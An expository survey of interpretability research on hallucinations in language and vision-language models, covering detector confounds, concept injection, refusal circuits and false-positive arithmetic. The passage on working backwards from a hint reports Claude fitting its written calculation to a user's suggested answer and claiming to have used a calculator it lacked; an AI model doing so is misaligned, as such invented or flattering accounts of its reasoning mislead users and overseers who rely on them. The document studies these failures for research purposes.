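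Word position is a serious problem for hallucination detectors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven methods for detecting invented objects in image captions in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, as the work on attention in LLaVA-1.5 also suggested. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, using an object's position in the caption to predict whether it was invented gave an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.834 for the best of the seven detectors.

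They then replaced each picture with a plain grey one, kept the original caption, and ran the detectors again. A detector that compares the caption with the picture should fail this test. The two detectors based on output probabilities and one that reads objects from the image vectors fell to chance or below. Two that compare image and word vectors fell to just above chance. The performance of the two attention-based detectors hardly changed.

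Deleting the sentences before an object lowered the attention-based scores, but replacing them with uninformative text did not. Chen and colleagues estimate that position accounts for 93% and 98% of the drop for the two detectors. To make hallucinated objects appear earlier, they asked the model to describe the smallest objects first. Both detectors then performed close to chance, which shows that they had been using almost no information from the image to find hallucinations.

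### Planting a concept

Removing an image shows what a model writes without evidence. *Concept injection* tests the link from feature to output by planting an activation and asking the model about it. The experimenter finds a direction for a concept, such as "bread", by recording activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. The next step is to add this direction while the model works on something else:

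$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and $\alpha = 0.2$ means the added vector is 20% as long as the original activation. The experimenter knows where the concept came from, so they can check whether the model's output identifies it as planted or wrongly treats it as part of the input.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether they noticed one. When the injection used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The model had to report an injection before writing the concept's name, because it could otherwise have worked out the answer from its own text. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one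 in 100 trials.

In another test, Lindsey injected a concept on the tokens of an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models could sometimes both name the concept when asked what they were thinking about and repeat the sentence exactly when asked. So models do not always mistake an injected concept for text. At high injection strengths the distinction broke down, and a model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust.

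Changing a model's activations can also make it confabulate. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of the word to the activations for the earlier text, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

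Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues extended the test to six vision-language models in *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026). The models had to state what they saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. With a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B correctly named 35% of the injected concepts as thoughts. When the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind, it named 3% of them. The other models did not show a comparable ability.

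Even Gemma often got the source wrong. It reported the planted concept as visible in 23% of trials at $\alpha = 0.2$ and in 51% at $\alpha = 0.4$. With an unrelated object in the picture, correct reports of the thought fell from 35% to 3%. Asking the question about injection first reduced them to zero. An extra push towards answering "yes" then restored them to 39%, so the information was still there. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that a model has no access to a feature.

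The position where a concept is injected also affects what the model reports. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts at the positions that hold the image, using directions computed from pictures. Gemma reported seeing these concepts in nearly half the trials and almost never reported them as injected. Random directions at the same positions, at a higher strength, led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could therefore detect a disturbance at those positions, but it often mistook a coherent concept for part of the picture.

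The same intervention affects ordinary captions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues planted the activation for an absent object at the image positions of 108 real photographs, which led Gemma to mention the object in 87% of its captions. They do not know whether hallucinations arise this way without intervention. The error was much harder to detect with a direct question. When asked whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma answered "yes" in only 12–19% of cases, compared with 7% when nothing had been planted. Planting an unrelated concept or a random direction had a similar effect.

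## Can false answers depend on the input, and sound ones ignore it?

If models hallucinate because they ignore the input, false answers should barely change when the input does, and sound answers should depend on features that respond to the input. Short factual questions test both predictions well, because the input is only a few words long and researchers can look up the right answer. A hallucination on such a question is a false statement about the world, since the model has no document to read.

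### False answers that depend on the question

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete 12,293 sentences that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. A wrong answer could come from something the model has learned to associate with that person, or just from the form of the sentence. For example, "The name of the father of [person] is" calls for some man's name. In their illustration, a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago is wrong, but it gives that answer because it associates Chicago with Obama. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it might have given the same answer for any unfamiliar name.

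To distinguish these cases, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved. If $P$ is the original set of probabilities and $Q$ is the set after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and about 0.69 if the two sets have no words in common. If blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 20% and raises that of "Portland" from 20% to 80%, the divergence is 0.19.

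Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold. They call a wrong answer with divergence above it an *associated hallucination* and any other wrong answer an *unassociated hallucination*. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and 8,787 wrong ones. Of the wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The associated share was 14% for Mistral-7B.

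The threshold is strict because it is the average divergence of the correct answers. Unless every correct answer has the same divergence, some must fall below the average, and about half would if the values were spread evenly around it. So an error can depend on the person as much as many correct answers do and still count as unassociated. The 16% is the share of errors that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, so the share that depends on it at all could be much larger.

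The divergence probably also depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives one name a probability of 90%, blocking attention can shift most of that probability elsewhere, but if it spreads its probability over hundreds of common names, the distribution may change little. Cheang and colleagues found that the predictions behind unassociated hallucinations were more spread out.

Associated hallucinations were more common for famous people. The table groups LLaMA-3-8B's answers by how often people view the person's Wikipedia page.

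| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The share of errors that are associated rises from about 1% in the lowest group to 29% in the highest. Famous people probably come up more often in users' questions than in a database sample, so the overall figure of 16% may understate how often users see this kind of error.

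### Why detectors miss these errors

Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on LLaMA-3-8B, with equal numbers of correct and false answers. The table gives the AUC for each kind of hallucination.

| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
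| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A further method, which compares five sampled answers with one another, had an AUC of 0.62 on associated hallucinations and 0.84 on unassociated ones.

Part of this contrast is circular. The associated group contains errors where attention to the name mattered more than it does for the average correct answer. A detector that relies on attention to the name should struggle with errors chosen this way and do well on the rest. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity for their attention experiments, and point to other experiments in which corrupting the activations at either the name or the last token had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations. But these experiments are not fully independent of the labels, which were assigned by blocking the attention that carries information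 from the name to the last token.

Measurements without any intervention are more convincing. Activations at the person's name were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token activations was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. This suggests that the sentences' shared wording influenced the last-token activations for unassociated hallucinations more than the name did.

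These signals seem to track whether the model is using what it has learned about a person, which is different from whether its answer is true. The AUC of 0.69 suggests that the last token's activations also carry some information about truth, but too little for a useful detector.

Training a model to decline ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing the false answers with refusals, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then declined 82% of the new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate on new cases of that kind to only 33%.

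A model that recognises a name often can't recall some of the facts about it. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on facts about footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of 3,669 subjects (51%), the model could recall at least one fact but not at least one other. A linear classifier that read the activations just before the answer distinguished the two kinds of fact with an AUC of about 0.90.

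That looks far better than Cheang and colleagues' results, but the task was easier. Tamoyan and colleagues count a fact as known if more of the right answer's tokens are among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. If a model answers "Chicago" while "Honolulu" is its second choice, it is wrong about a fact that this method would count as known. The classifier detects facts whose right answers the model ranks very low, which are probably more like the unassociated cases.

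### Working backwards from a hint

False statements can also depend on the wrong part of the input. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tests in which Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily do. These tests come from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced "Austin" through features for Texas.

In one test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer to be 4. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees. The researchers traced the 0.8 to features for the user's 4 and for division by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it. Suppressing these features made an answer starting with 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested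 answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one.

A comparison problem required the square root of 0.64. The model used the square root of 64 instead and got 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

Without a hint, the model sometimes wrote that it had found the cosine with a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation and concluded that the answer was probably a guess. Their method captures only part of what the network computes, so they could not rule out that the number had some influence on the answer. The guess might also reflect the fact that the cosine of a random large number is most often close to 1 or −1.

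Both answers are confabulations, because the model presents them as the result of a calculation that did not produce them. A test that checks only whether the output depends on the prompt would catch at most the second. The answer given with the hint depends heavily on the prompt, since changing the 4 changes it every time. But the evidence for a cosine is the angle, so the test has to change the 23423 and keep the hint fixed.

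### Constants behind correct answers

Sound answers can depend on features that barely respond to the input, contrary to the second prediction. Massive activations hardly vary from text to text, yet LLaMA2-7B cannot work without them. Sun and colleagues found the same in LLaMA2-13B, where the largest activation averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. Setting the massive activations to zero cut average accuracy from 71.94% to 37.50%, while setting them to their averages barely changed it (71.92%). Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not hurt performance.

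In this larger model the massive activations always appear at the first token, whatever the word is. From there they affect the rest of the text through attention. The tokens that carry them attract most of the attention in later layers, so a head's output at any position splits into two parts:

$$o = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{M}} s_k v_k + \sum_{k \notin \mathcal{M}} s_k v_k.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains the tokens with massive activations, $s_k$ is the attention to token $k$, and $v_k$ is the information that token supplies. The first sum is nearly the same for every input, so it works like the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. This is probably useful because attention weights have to add up to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere harmless. When Sun and colleagues trained models with such a constant explicitly built into each attention layer, the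 massive activations did not develop.

Newer models also have massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, which is more than a common 16-bit number format can store. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in the input to one MLP layer. If that number rises above a threshold at some token (or falls below it, in some models), the layer produces massive activations there.

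A search for features that don't depend on the input but affect the output would rank massive activations first. These activations are present both when these models answer correctly and when they hallucinate, so finding one gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

### Features that are active on many tokens

Most SAE features are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some, called *dense* features, are active on 10% to 50% of them and so look like candidates for input-insensitivity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense features in Gemma 2 2B reflect something in the model itself, although many researchers had suspected that they were accidents of SAE training. When they removed the directions of the dense features from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, the new SAE learned almost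 no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before.

A feature can also be active often without being constant. If a feature is either on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of tokens, its variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a feature active on half of all tokens and about 0.01 for one active on 1% of them, so by this measure the dense feature varies about 25 times as much. A dense feature comes close to ignoring the input only if it is active on nearly every token, like toy feature C.

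The dense features that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain responded to the text, though often not to its subject. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Their values would hardly change if "Rome" replaced "Paris" in Marta's note, but a model needs this information to predict where a sentence will end. Others affect the model's confidence in its predictions. Removing one pair of features lowered the spread of the next-word probabilities, mostly by changing the normalisation step that rescales the final activations.

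A stranger group of features follows the main ideas of whatever text the model is reading. These features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one text, a pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference. Steering the model towards one member of a pair often moved its continuation towards the idea that member had followed earlier in the same text.

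To check whether the features also had a fixed meaning, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues had a language model judge which member of the pair each continuation matched. It rated 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. Such a feature depends strongly on its input, but no single concept describes it. If a researcher labelled the feature "casinos" from one text and then tested that label on others, the feature would seem to activate regardless of the input.

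### A refusal that names switch off

Declining to answer can be a sound response to a question about an unknown person. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These are on by default because they receive input from features that are active on any chat between a human and an assistant, so the model would start from a refusal whatever the question.

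The question about Michael Jordan turned the refusal off. Features specific to Jordan activated others for known people and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. A simplified version of this circuit is

$$R = \max(0,\; 1 - K),$$

where $R$ is the activation of the "can't answer" features and $K$ is the combined activation of the "known" ones. For Batkin, $K = 0$ and $R = 1$, so the model declines. For Jordan, $K = 1$ and $R = 0$, so it answers "basketball". Any two unknown names give the same $R$, which means that swapping one for the other would make the refusal look insensitive to the name.

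A hallucination can begin when $K$ is high for a name but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

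This is the opposite of what the idea about input-insensitive features predicts. Refusing would have been the sound response, and the refusal comes largely from a default that ignores the name. The hallucination starts because the name turns that default off. The invented part also depends on the input, since the model credited a deep-learning researcher with a deep-learning paper. Anthropic calls the error a "misfire" of the "known answer" circuit.

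The interventions fit this account, but not perfectly. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a sport, often chess, but activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan was not enough to make it decline to answer. Clear effects generally required setting the features far above their normal activations, which suggests that these features are only part of the mechanism.

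### Do these features work at normal strength?

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for SAE features that were active on one group much more often than on the other in all four categories. The best "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". Steering with it made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown subjects. Steering with the best "known" feature led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when it would otherwise have declined.

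The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activations, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering and then tried smaller changes. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they changed the feature only at the last token of the name, and only to a high value from its normal range, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant.

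They also copied the features' values between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. In the unmodified model, the refusal rates for the two groups differed by 27.7 points. Copying the "unknown" feature's value into questions about known subjects reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying in the reverse direction removed 7%. For the "known" feature, the corresponding figures were 5% and 20%. None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

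The model seems to have the information at that position, though. It answered more accurately when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the end of the name from the common-name question to the rare-name question recovered nearly all of the 11-point gain in accuracy, while copying only the "known" feature recovered none. So Gemma 2's features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names well, but there is little evidence that either one alone determines whether the model answers. Che and Li did not test Claude's features, where the proposed mechanism involves whole groups of features.

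Groups of features have been harder to interpret in a larger model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search in 2026 on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with more than ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown subjects with an AUC of 0.814, but steering with it did not make the model better at deciding when to decline.

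Removing 200 features together had a clear effect, far larger than removing 200 random ones. For known subjects, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of right answers fell from 8% to 0%. Replies that were neither right nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%, so at least seven of the 15 additional percentage points of wrong answers came from these replies. Without a check of the answers, the effect could be mistaken for an improvement in when the model declined. The features therefore matter for recalling facts as well as for declining. The initial 8% is surprisingly low for subjects the model is supposed to know, which makes it hard to say what the "known" label meant here.

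### Models that answer by default

Refusal is not the starting point in every model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer or with the necessary evidence missing. They compared the highest logit among words that begin an answer with the highest among words that begin a refusal:

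$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refuse}}.$$

The model usually answers if the margin $\Delta$ is positive and declines if it is negative. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, so the models were responding to the missing evidence. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result, so a model could give a false answer even though its computation responded to the missing evidence.

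Small models may also decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with the missing fact. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events named a year. It never declined obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. The year seems to trigger the refusal, so a correct "I don't know" can depend on the input without depending on whether the model knows the answer.

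Kazei found a direction in the last layer that separates upcoming refusals from upcoming false answers, but found no SAE feature specific to false answers. In this model, a false answer looks like an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction made replies begin like refusals, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations led to a refusal just as often.

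### How many flags would be right?

Even a test that works better than chance can be wrong most of the time when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's sentences are unsupported, and that a test based on input dependence flags 70% of these but also 30% of the supported ones. In 1,000 sentences, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 35 | 15 | 50 |
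| Supported | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 flags are right, or 11%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unsupported sentences, $s$ the share of them that the test catches and $f$ the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

$f$ would have to fall from 30% to 3.7% for half of the flags to be right at the same catch rate. That is difficult for a test of input dependence, because a model may write a supported sentence from memory, with or without the source. The test could still help to decide what to check first, because its flags are right about twice as often as random choices, and only 2.2% of the sentences it passes are unsupported.

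The same calculation applies to false answers. At one setting, a detector in Cheang and colleagues' experiments caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, the figures were 60% and 32%. If 5% of answers were false, 38% of the flags would be right if all the false answers were unassociated hallucinations, and 9% if they were all associated.

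The threshold that defines the two groups could also be used to flag likely errors, meaning every answer that depends on the person's name less than the average correct answer does. This test would flag 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers. Cheang and colleagues do not report the share of correct answers below the threshold, but suppose it is half. On their questions, where 71% of all answers were wrong, 81% of the flagged answers would then be wrong. If only 5% of all answers were wrong, and the test still flagged 84% of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones, 8% of the flagged answers would be wrong.
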